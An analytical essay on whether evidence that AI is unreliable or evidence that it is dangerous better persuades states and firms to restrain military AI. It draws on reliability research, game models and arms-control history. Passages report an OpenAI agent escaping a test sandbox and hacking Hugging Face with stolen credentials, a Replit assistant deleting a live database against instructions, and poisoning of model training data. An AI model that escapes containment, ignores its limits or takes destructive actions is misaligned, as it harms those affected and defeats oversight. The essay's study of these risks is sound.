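# Can Evidence That AI Is Unreliable, Rather Than Dangerous, Build Coalitions for Restraint?

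## What counts as unreliability, danger and restraint

Armed forces and companies are putting artificial intelligence (AI) into weapons, intelligence work and everyday software, and some officials, scientists and campaigners want them to hold back from some of these uses. Those who argue for restraint can cite evidence that AI fails, or evidence that it works so well that others have reason to fear it. The question is which kind of evidence leads governments and firms to hold back, above all in military AI, and whether they keep doing so when circumstances change.

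Two imaginary targeting systems show the difference between unreliability and danger. One mistakes a bus for a tank, and the other finds every tank in a country within an hour. A government has selfish reasons not to use the first system, whatever its neighbours do, because the system wastes missiles, kills civilians and might next misidentify one of the government's own trucks. The second system gives its owner no such reason. It threatens the country whose tanks it can find, and its owner becomes alarmed only when a rival looks likely to build the same thing. Both governments might then prefer an agreed limit to a standoff in which each has reason to shoot early.

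Or both might rush to build one, since fear can lead to buying weapons as easily as to signing a treaty. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that uncertainty about what AI weapons will do in battle has already fed arms races, and that policymakers may overestimate their effect rather than risk investing too little.

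Both systems have real-world parallels. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list among the risks of military AI a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the data company Palantir that combines satellite, radar, acoustic and other feeds and uses image-recognition models to detect and track vehicles. They warn that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny, so it is unclear how close the platform comes to the one-hour tank-finder. Their main argument is that a criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another. A complaint about a drone's target recognition, for example, has little bearing on software that schedules fuel deliveries.

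### The terms

**Reliability** is how consistently a system does what it is meant to do under stated conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) holds that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, documented evidence and an "operational envelope", meaning the users, inputs and surroundings the claim covers. Suppose the makers of the system that hit the bus promised good results in daylight over open ground, and the bus was driving through a foggy town. The system was then outside its envelope, so the strike doesn't disprove the promise. Whether an army can keep a weapon inside its envelope during a war is a separate question.

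A high average score on a test does not establish reliability either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. The agents attempted 165 general-assistant problems and 26 customer-service cases, five times each. The researchers computed (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded, and averaged the results across tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The measure ignores ability on purpose, because nobody will trust an agent with a task it always fails.

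Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability, which also included robustness and predictability, rose only slightly. It improved moderately on the customer-service cases and hardly at all on the general problems. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Critics who call a model unreliable and critics who call it alarmingly capable can therefore both be right.

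**Predictability** is how well people can foresee what a system will do in a given setting and what effects it will have. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of an AI weapon patrolling a border that misreads warning shots as an attack and returns fire. Rabanser and colleagues measure something narrower, whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Recent models do better than older ones on average, but on the general problems their confidence has become no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If an agent reports 80 per cent confidence in every answer and gets 80 per cent of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor decide which answers to check.

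**Brittleness** is good performance in familiar conditions that collapses when conditions change slightly. The forest-trained model is one example. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a less obvious one, in which developers train a weapon on data from many climates but test it only in temperate Europe. As they tune it to those tests, it gets worse in other climates that its training data covered. Even trivial changes can lower performance. Most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested coped well with simulated software faults, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded.

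**Verification** checks that a system meets its specification, and **validation** checks that it does what users need in real conditions. Suppose a contract requires a drone to fly home within ten seconds of losing its radio link. Engineers can verify that in an afternoon. Validation might then show that jamming at the front cuts the link on every flight, so the drone meets its specification but never reaches a target. Armed forces look for such problems with an **operational test**, a trial run in realistic conditions by ordinary users rather than the developer.

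An **autonomous weapon system** is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This definition follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. An early example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). Simmons-Edler and colleagues count Harpy among the older weapons that behave predictably, because its tracking functions were simple. Autonomy is therefore separate from unreliability, which is also common in software that has no autonomy.

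### Three complaints under one name

People who call a system unreliable may mean that it fails, that it surprises its users, or that nobody can check it. These complaints overlap in practice, but they require different evidence and suggest different responses.

A critic who wants to show that a system fails needs an example of a task it should have done but did not. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Failures like this are the easiest to prove, because someone can count the errors or point to the damage. They are also the easiest to answer, because a developer can correct a known error and show that it is gone.

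A system can surprise people without malfunctioning. The border system may have detected gunfire accurately and responded as its designers intended, but none of them had thought about warning shots. Retraining addresses only surprises that have already happened. To guard against others, commanders can restrict where the system operates or keep a person in a position to stop it, so complaints about surprising behavior seem to lead more directly to limits on use.

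Even a system with a spotless record can face the complaint that nobody can check it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that auditors may be unable to tell with much confidence why a modern targeting model makes its decisions. Pan and colleagues add that test evidence covers only the exact configuration tested, and expires when the model, its data or its connected tools change. Answering one complaint can therefore revive another. If an army retrains its forest model on pictures of the desert, it fixes the failure, but its old test results no longer apply to the model it uses.

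### Events that show both weakness and power

Evidence of unreliability is a test, audit, accident or proof that shows a system fails, surprises its users or cannot be checked. Evidence of power is a demonstration that a system can do something effective or destructive enough to make others fear it. Some events provide both kinds of evidence.

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, while the company was evaluating them (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The hacking was skilled, but it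 was a serious failure as a way of taking a test.

When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, he combined danger and unreliability in the phrase "dangerous models that fail to follow instructions". OpenAI called the event unprecedented, but Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable" and blames poor security practices, as Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

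Reliability scores like those described above could miss an agent like this. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be consistent, robust and well calibrated while it pursues goals its user never intended. Such an agent is still unreliable under the broader definition, because it isn't doing what it is meant to do, and it becomes more dangerous as it gets better at pursuing those goals.

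The Hugging Face attack required both disobedience and skill, so it belongs in a mixed class. An agent that ignored its limits but achieved nothing would have produced a bug report. An equally skilled agent that broke in only on command would have been a weapon, and people would have asked who controlled it. Which side a mixed event supports depends on the reason people gave for holding back afterwards and the measures they chose. A firm that keeps an agent away from outside networks until it follows instructions is responding to unreliability, while a firm that withholds an obedient model because of what customers might do with it is responding to the model's power. Where nobody can separate the reasons, the event isn't evidence for either side.

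### What can follow a demonstrated defect

**Restraint** means not deploying a system, delaying it, narrowing its permitted uses, keeping human control over it, or accepting a rule that requires one of these. Such a rule might come from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A **restraint coalition** is a group of states, firms, officials or campaigners that exercises restraint together or presses others to do so. Restraint is only one of the options open to an army that learns its system mistakes buses for tanks.

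| Response | What the army does |
|---|---|
| Restraint | Leaves the system in storage, or lets it fire only after a person confirms each target |
| Repair | Retrains the system on pictures of buses, then deploys it |
| Change of supplier | Cancels the contract and deploys a competitor's system |
| Concealment | Classifies the test results and deploys the system |
| No change | Accepts the dead bus passengers as a cost of war |

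Repair is the response most easily confused with restraint, because both begin with someone admitting a fault. The Department of Defense explains in its directive that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not "never engaging targets". Changing supplier is also a form of repair, but it has its own row because it can look like a rejection of the technology when the buyer has rejected only one firm. Concealment distorts the record because outsiders can study only the defects that somebody failed to hide or chose to publish.

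Some measures are hard to classify as repair or restraint. Pan and colleagues treat tightening an agent's permissions as a repair, like retraining. That is fair if the agent keeps doing the same job more safely. But if it can no longer do some of its jobs, its owner has narrowed the permitted uses, which is restraint. A delay for repairs is also restraint for as long as it lasts. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that by late August OpenAI had slowed its development of frontier models, the most advanced ones, while it strengthened its safeguards. The work on safeguards was repair, but the slowdown was restraint, and a sceptic would want to know whether it continued after that work was finished.

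Five questions help to sort one case from another:

1. What did the evidence show: failure, surprise, a system that nobody could check, power, or some mixture?
2. Who produced it? A developer, a military tester, a journalist and a rival government have different access and different motives.
3. Who changed their conduct? The owner of a defective system may hold back while everyone else carries on.
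4. For how long? A pause that ends with the next software update differs from a rule that survives it.
5. What else could explain the change? Budgets, lawsuits, elections and better substitutes also stop projects.

The fifth is usually the hardest to answer. Anduril, an American weapons company, makes drones called Altius that can recognise and track targets on their own and, according to Just Security, could carry out a whole mission. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to decide whether to engage each target. This requirement is restraint by any definition. Just Security says such policies often result from remaining technical limitations, which would make unreliability the cause. But the laws of war and how much risk an army will accept also shape them, and an outsider who knows only that an operator must approve each engagement cannot tell which of these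 is the reason.

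## The case that unreliability persuades best

Anduril's rule that an operator must approve each engagement protects both civilians and any friendly troops near the target. People who think evidence of unreliability persuades better than evidence of danger argue from this overlap. To refuse a weapon that may hit his own side, a commander doesn't have to be altruistic, trust the enemy, sign a treaty or think the weapon immoral.

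### A weapon that endangers its owner

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, gives the fullest military version of the argument. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he sets aside legal and moral questions, assumes that the weapon usually works, and asks how much damage it could do between when it starts to fail and when a person can stop it.

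He compares several weapons that home in on enemy radars and could share the same targeting software. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator has chosen. The Harpy drone searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but it can hit only one target. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours. If a software fault made all of them mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the HARM's operator would see the first missile go wrong and stop firing. The Harpy's operator could also stop launching, but may have no way to recall the drones already in the air. The larger drone could keep attacking friendly radars until it ran out of missiles.

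Every drone of that type would have the same fault, so a whole fleet could attack its own side at once, which Scharre calls "mass fratricide". Tired soldiers also shoot at friends, but not all at once for the same reason. He concludes that "the military necessity of autonomous weapons must be quite high" to justify the risk. He wants a person to authorise each target wherever communications allow.

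Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz write in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security), that "militaries want technologies that work, especially on the battlefield." They add that defence bureaucracies have their own strong interest in fielding robust equipment and already have procedures for checking it. A campaigner who can show that a weapon fails therefore has potential allies inside defence ministries. But Scharre and Horowitz also write that armed forces arguably put safety second to keeping up with their adversaries, and that they treat accidents as a routine part of training. The report is good evidence that militaries want reliable weapons, but weaker evidence that this outweighs the pressure to compete.

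Mary "Missy" Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who is now an engineering professor, provides evidence that AI is brittle. Armed forces seldom publish their failures, so *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) examines the crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023. In half of them, another vehicle rear-ended the self-driving car, which may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there. Rear-end collisions make up about 30 per cent of crashes among human drivers. In another third, the self-driving car responded badly to someone else's unexpected action. Designers had anticipated neither of these problems, only the missed objects and bad route plans that accounted for the remaining 17 per cent.

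These figures suggest that a developer's list of likely failures can omit the most common ones. They are shares of crashes, so they do not show that the cars crash more often than human drivers. The fault that makes a car brake for a shadow might make a weapon fire at one. Cummings warns of "unacceptable dangers to both military personnel and civilians" if governments deploy such weapons without realistic testing and human oversight.

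Cummings mainly wants to fix AI weapons through physical test ranges and shared test protocols. She considers a ban on AI in weapons impractical because the same technology runs household devices. She is stricter about generative AI, which produces text and images. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) calls for a moratorium until researchers can model and predict the technology's hallucinations, meaning its confident errors. Her evidence that generative AI is bad at mathematics is already dated, because it comes from models of 2023 and 2024 that newer ones have far surpassed, but her demand that the errors be predictable has held up better.

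Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argues that nobody can check the system. *Mind the Gap* (2024), which she wrote with Myers West and Whittaker, examines the use of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, in military intelligence and targeting. Military systems normally require traceability, a record of everything that went into their development. A commercial model learns from text and images scraped from the web and from the ratings of many hired workers. An enemy could plant corrupt examples in the data or pay someone to give bad ratings, and the army that bought the model might never find out.

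Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that such models may be impossible to secure to a military standard, and that the added risks may outweigh any benefit. They cite Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, who described commercial models as "not recommended for operational use cases". Their argument also makes fear of a rival a reason for caution, since a more capable adversary is more likely to exploit the weakness. Suppliers can reason similarly, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it refused to let its models control fully autonomous weapons.

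### Why failure is easier to argue about

Outside the military, the case rests on how people argue and what the law lets them do. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) reviewed 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which a product sold as AI or as data-driven did harm because it failed. They point out that people must weigh a working product's benefits against its harms, and will disagree about the balance, whereas a product that doesn't work has few benefits to weigh.

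When an AI product doesn't work, officials can use powers they already have. In the United States, these include powers under laws on deceptive marketing, defective products, warranties and fraud. "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find," Raji and colleagues write. But consumer law mainly protects buyers and users. It would do little for people hit by a defective missile, though it might help the army that bought it.

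Raji and colleagues also worry that critics who exaggerate what AI can do end up advertising it. They use the historian Lee Vinsel's word for this, "criti-hype". A general who hears that a targeting system is terrifyingly effective may well want to buy it. Evidence that the system hits friendly vehicles is less likely to have that effect. They also call fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature". The Hugging Face attack has since made that judgement out of date, but their legal argument does not depend on it.

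### A threshold for holding back

A simple model shows when self-interest is enough to produce restraint and when a coalition can add something. Suppose a system's owner gains A if it works, loses L if it fails, and gets zero by not deploying it. If the system fails with probability p, deploying it is worth (1 − p)A − pL on average, which is negative whenever p is greater than A/(A + L).

Suppose A is 10 and L is 30. The threshold is then 10/40, so an army that thinks only of itself holds back if it expects the system to fail more than 25 per cent of the time. If a rival deploys, a working system becomes more valuable, because the army would otherwise face the rival's weapon without one of its own. If A rises to 30, the threshold rises to 30/60, or 50 per cent.

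| Chance of failure | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival deploys | Result between two similar rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Deploy | Deploy | Both deploy |
| 25% to 50% | Hold back | Deploy | Both hold back, or both deploy |
| Above 50% | Hold back | Hold back | Both hold back |

A coalition that relies on promises changes the outcome only in the middle band, because above it each army would have held back anyway, and below it each would break its promise unless somebody could punish it.

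At a failure rate of 40 per cent, deploying against a rival that holds back loses 6 points on average (6 − 12), while deploying against a rival that has already deployed gains 6 (18 − 12). Neither side therefore expects to gain from cheating as long as it believes the other is complying. An agreement to give up a dependable weapon lacks this advantage, because at a failure rate of 10 per cent a cheat gains 6 points even when everyone else complies. The strongest theoretical reason to prefer evidence of unreliability is that it can produce agreements the parties want to keep.

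The rival armies still have to trust each other, and they need more trust as the weapon becomes more reliable. At a failure rate of 40 per cent, an army should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more likely than not to deploy. At 30 per cent, deploying is worthwhile if the army sees even a 14 per cent chance that its rival will. The coalition can therefore collapse well before the weapon is reliable enough for either side to want to deploy it even if the other held back.

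People do seem to make their caution conditional in this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. The participants were not generals and had no troops at risk, so the experiment supports the pattern but provides little evidence of where the thresholds lie.

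### Where the assumptions give way

The threshold of 25 per cent assumes that the army bears the whole loss. If 20 of the 30 points fall on foreign civilians whom its commanders ignore, L drops to 10, and the thresholds rise to 50 per cent when the rival holds back and 75 per cent when it deploys. A weapon the army would have rejected as too unreliable can then seem worth using, even though its defects are unchanged.

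Two civilian cases from Raji and colleagues fit this pattern. MD Anderson, an American cancer hospital, cancelled its contracts for IBM's Watson system after a project that cost $62 million and produced no results. The hospital was paying for a product that did not help it. But in Indiana, the governor persisted with an automated welfare system that raised denials of applications by 54 per cent, and much of the harm fell on the applicants. Khlaaf and colleagues describe something similar in war. They link error-prone Israeli targeting systems, including Lavender and Gospel, to a large civilian death toll in Gaza, yet supporters have promoted the systems as vital to Israel's operations. Evidence of harm to civilians may trouble a commander, but the harm affects the army's own interests only if courts, allies or voters penalise the army for it.

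The model also assumes that a system must work to be useful. Raji and colleagues note that New York's transport authority ran a trial of facial recognition with a reported error rate of 100 per cent, and the programme continued. No value of A can justify that, since a system that always fails never produces it. Somebody must have expected some other benefit from continuing. That expectation may have been sensible, because trials exist to expose faults, but Raji and colleagues also observe that public agencies can adopt AI as a symbol of progress. Armies have a further reason to keep weapons that don't work, since a missile that would miss can still deter an enemy who believes it would hit.

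Leaders may also misjudge p. Scharre imagines telling policymakers that a weapon has a 1 in 10 chance of fratricide, which would alarm them, or 1 in 10,000, which would sound safe. But the overall risk also depends on how many times the weapon encounters friendly forces. If the encounters are independent and one friendly death is enough for the army to lose the full 30 points, a 1 in 10,000 weapon passes the 25 per cent threshold after about 2,900 encounters and the 50 per cent threshold after about 6,900. The Patriot air defence system's potential encounters with friendly forces numbered in the millions, according to a Pentagon advisory board that Scharre cites. At that scale, a 1 in 10,000 weapon could cause hundreds of fratricides in a major campaign.

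Organisations may also distort the estimate as it passes up to senior decision-makers. After the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Columbia broke up fewer than 100 missions after Challenger. A commander who hears only an estimate like the managers' will deploy with a clear conscience, and more testing may not reveal the error, because measuring such rare failures takes an enormous number of trials.

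The opposite error is also possible. *AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 report from the American defence research organisation CNA, found that the problems people commonly worry about in AI weapons pose little real risk of fratricide or civilian casualties, because critics overlook the larger military process in which a weapon operates. That is a fair reply to anyone who judges a weapon by its software alone, but it is less reassuring about weapons meant to remove people from that process.

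Finally, the table assumes that both rivals' weapons are equally unreliable. Suppose instead that one army's system fails 40 per cent of the time and the other's 20 per cent. The second army deploys whatever its rival does. The first then deploys too, because 40 per cent is below the 50 per cent threshold it uses once its rival has deployed. To hold a coalition together, evidence of unreliability has to cover everyone's systems. Proof that one country's system is worse than its rival's could persuade that country to spend more on catching up.

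Mistaken beliefs about the rival can have the same effect. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) notes that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and raise the risk of disaster, while one that learns it is far behind may give up the race. Scharre accepts that military underdogs, or states fighting for survival, may also "quite logically" run bigger risks with their own weapons.

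### When a safer weapon raises the risk

In the small model, repairing a weapon can cause more accidents than it prevents if its unreliability was keeping armies from using it. Two armies that hold back from a weapon with a 40 per cent failure rate suffer no failures. If engineers cut the rate to 20 per cent, both armies deploy it, and the chance that at least one system fails rises from zero to 36 per cent. If both had already been using the weapon, the same repair would have cut that chance from 64 per cent to 36.

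*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion from a more elaborate model. Two states race to deploy a risky technology. In each round, a state can wait and perhaps learn more, deploy a modest version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of coming first, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, in which each state loses 1 point. A state that is beaten in the race loses between 0 and 1 point, an amount the researchers call enmity. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

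In one worked example enmity is low, at 0.3, and one state is ahead. The results depend on the chance that the powerful version causes a disaster each time a state tries it:

- Above about 20 per cent, both states can wait, and they use only the modest version if the laggard catches up.
- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard still waits, but both use the powerful version if they draw level.
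- Below about 17 per cent, both use the powerful version at every stage.

An engineer who reduced the danger from 21 per cent to 16 would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Economists call it risk compensation when people take less care because a danger has fallen. Below 17 per cent, further improvements reduce the total risk because the states have no caution left to abandon. Stafford and colleagues calculated these results for the safest stable outcome available to the states, so real rivals could do worse. The range between the best and worst outcomes was widest where each state would refrain only if it expected the other to, as in the middle band of the small model.

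Very hostile states are more willing to deploy their most dangerous versions, so safety work starts to help sooner. According to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind will cut corners if the rivals are bitter enemies and it has a reasonable chance of winning with what it has. In that case, the shared risk falls if it catches up. The state waits if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is weak.

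Stafford and colleagues apply this reasoning to autonomous weapons. They wrote in 2022 that major powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of horrific mistakes, and that partial progress on safety might convince governments the weapons were safe enough while substantial dangers remained. They suggest that researchers should sometimes withhold small safety advances from rival powers until they can offer large ones, or work to make a less potent version of a weapon safer so that states choose it instead. A testing programme of the kind Cummings wants could weaken a coalition if it removed the obvious faults first and left the rare ones.

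A bargain may keep a laggard out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models one in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides keep the bargain without an outside enforcer.

All of this is theory, and one of its assumptions favours restraint. *Safety Not Guaranteed* assumes that a disaster is always worse than losing the race, which a government facing conquest might dispute. The paper tests the assumption that matters most to the self-interest argument by changing the model so that a disaster harms mainly the state that caused it. A state then has no reason to deploy early to forestall a rival's recklessness, but the main results survive, and competition can still push both sides into risks that neither would run alone. The paper cites the American air force of the Second World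 War, which kept rushing to replace its old aircraft with faster ones even as accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

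## The case that danger persuades best

People who think danger persuades better than unreliability expect most institutions to behave like that wartime air force. Once engineers can describe a fault, the institution funds a repair and the programme continues. But engineers cannot repair a weapon that people fear because it works, so its opponents have to ask every country that might build it to accept a limit.

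The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently contains both responses. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes how states negotiated it. Doswald-Beck took part as a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Article 1 forbids armies to use such weapons. Article 2 covers other military lasers, such as range-finders, which can cause the same injury by accident, and asks only for "all feasible precautions", including training. Revulsion at deliberate blinding explains only part of the difference, because armies also depended on their range-finders. Britain warned that a stricter rule would make its other weapons less accurate.

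### Rivals who can destroy each other

Fear can bring rivals together when each sees that a weapon could ruin them both. The usual example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war.

Supporters of a direct line between the two leaders had raised the idea without success as early as 1958, according to Miller (2024). In July 1962, the Soviet Union proposed better communications between heads of government, but only as part of a much larger disarmament plan, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The crisis made the idea urgent. The United States made a new proposal that December, and the two governments agreed on a hotline in June 1963.

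In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* traces more than eight years of talks, which had stalled over inspections. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would discover how far it had exaggerated its arsenal. After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev reopened the subject in private letters, and their negotiators finished in 12 days. The negotiators also left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspections, so fear doesn't explain all of that speed.

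Neither agreement stopped anyone from building bombs. Only the test ban counts as restraint, because it narrowed what the three governments could do, while the hotline did not restrict weapons. The fear behind the hotline was partly a fear of unreliability. Stanley Center (2020) explains that deliberate nuclear war seemed unlikely because it would be so devastating, and that the main worry was a war started by accident, misperception or miscommunication. People had misread each other for centuries, but hydrogen bombs made the consequences intolerable. Someone who favours evidence of unreliability could fairly cite this example as partial support.

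### A weapon that shames its owner

Stigma can deter even a government that has nothing to fear from the weapon, because using it, or even owning it, would be a disgrace.

Blinding lasers carried no stigma at first. Sweden and Switzerland proposed in 1986 to declare laser attacks on people illegal, but Doswald-Beck writes that most governments showed little interest because they thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 to find out whether the weapons were real and what they would do to people. Opponents of a ban replied that blindness was better than death. The lasers' accuracy also made them harder to condemn, since they did not strike indiscriminately. The case against them had almost nothing to do with malfunction. In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, linking the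 new weapon to one that people already abhorred.

In spring 1995 Norinco, a Chinese arms company, handed out a leaflet at an arms fair advertising a portable laser that could injure enemies' eyes. Meanwhile, the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people permanently from up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck says this news helped the campaign, because it shook ministries that had thought the weapon lay far in the future and showed that many armies would soon be able to buy one.

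The United States had been the only country to oppose a treaty outright at the preparatory talks that January. In May, Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, and on 1 September the Pentagon announced that it would support a ban. States adopted the treaty on 13 October. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle laser the same month, and Norinco appears to have withdrawn its own.

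The American cancellation of the rifle laser is the best evidence that stigma mattered, because the treaty's wording could have allowed the United States to keep it. Article 3 exempts injuries caused incidentally by lasers used against optical equipment, and the rifle laser was officially meant for that use. But the Pentagon also said it hoped to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading, so it may have been protecting its own soldiers' eyes as well as its reputation.

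Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998) reproduces an ICRC statement that blinding lasers were the first weapon since exploding bullets in 1868 to be outlawed before reaching the battlefield. Doswald-Beck mentions one partial exception, a dazzling laser that Britain put on warships in the early 1980s and later removed. The ban has no verification system, and states may still develop and stockpile the weapons, as FAS points out. A government could therefore cheat with little risk of getting caught, which suggests that those that comply do so from shame or because they don't much want the weapon. The second explanation is hard to rule out, because armies kept every other use of lasers and already had many ways to disable an enemy soldier.

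A writer in War Room (2024), the online journal of the US Army War College, doubts that stigma can generally do much. The article argues that moral objections have a "dismal record" of limiting horrible weapons, and that rules for how armies use a technology have done better. The laser ban is an exception, though states may have given up little by accepting it.

### Alarmed voters

A leader who accepts a limit on weapons risks being called weak, and public alarm can give that leader political cover. In 1959 radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States, and as people learned about fallout they began to protest against nuclear tests. Even a bomb that worked perfectly contaminated the milk, so better engineering offered no easy answer to the protesters.

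Alarm can also push a leader away from restraint. In June 1961 Khrushchev threatened war over Berlin, and a Gallup poll the next month found that Americans approved of nuclear testing by two to one. They had reason to fear both the fallout and the Soviet Union. According to the JFK Library, Kennedy had to win over a fearful public and a divided Senate before it approved the test ban by 80 votes to 19. The alarm gave him an argument, but he still had to convince people which danger was greater.

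The 1995 conference points to another limit of alarm. States called it because campaigners had aroused public anger about landmines, and Sweden had to press hard to get lasers onto the agenda. Yet the landmine talks broke down there, while the less famous laser ban went through. Armies already owned and used mines, and alarm over a weapon in such wide use seems to have been enough to start negotiations but not to finish them on time.

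### Fear in the debate on military AI

Kritski and Almeida (2026) argue in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that fear should help shape the rules for AI weapons. They draw on the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote in 1979 that people can agree more easily on the evils they must avoid than on the good they hope to achieve. Imagining the worst outcome therefore shows people what needs protecting. Kritski and Almeida also claim that fear of nuclear catastrophe built public support for arms control, and that pressure from scientists and governments led to the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

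Their history shows that fear often comes before an agreement, but they do not examine cases in which people were afraid and no agreement followed. They also concede that Washington and Beijing both recognise the risks of advanced AI, yet neither will slow down because each thinks doing so would benefit the other. Some of the dangers they want people to fear are errors, accidents and systems that even their creators only partly understand, which are forms of unreliability made frightening by what the weapons can do.

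António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appeals to revulsion more directly. In a Geneva speech in July 2026, published by the UN as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he called autonomous weapons "killer robots" and "morally repugnant", and urged states not to wait for an atrocity before banning them. In November he told the Security Council that putting AI into nuclear command systems would be "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But when he spoke about AI in general in New Delhi in February 2026, he asked for "less hype, less fear, more facts and evidence", according to Open's *Guterres Urges Science-Led Global Cooperation*. He seems to think that most AI should be tested and managed, but that machines that decide to kill should be banned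 however well they perform.

The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, combines the two kinds of argument. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026) reports that he wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and thinks a machine must never have the power to decide whether someone lives or dies. He also wants to ban weapons whose effects their users cannot fully understand, predict, explain and control. Making a weapon more predictable could satisfy the second demand but not the first.

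The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told governments that "public alarm is growing" in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), which cites reports of civilian harm from military AI in Iran and Gaza. The coalition counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty, but it also says that autonomous weapons have already reached the battlefield in Ukraine. That makes them harder to stigmatise than blinding lasers, which few armies had to give up, and more like landmines.

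### When a demonstration starts a race

The main objection to relying on danger is that proving a technology is powerful also makes rivals want it. Before a demonstration, a finance minister can refuse to pay for a weapon that may never work. Afterwards, rivals know that somebody can build it, roughly what it does, and that they don't have it. A more frightening demonstration gives them a stronger reason to catch up.

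The nuclear record supports both this objection and the case for fear. The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped testing in November 1958. In August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would start again, and over three months it set off 31 bombs, one of them the largest in history. Kennedy tried diplomacy first, but American tests in the atmosphere resumed the following April. The Soviet tests were not the only cause. Kennedy's advisers had already been pressing him to test because they suspected the Soviet Union of testing in secret.

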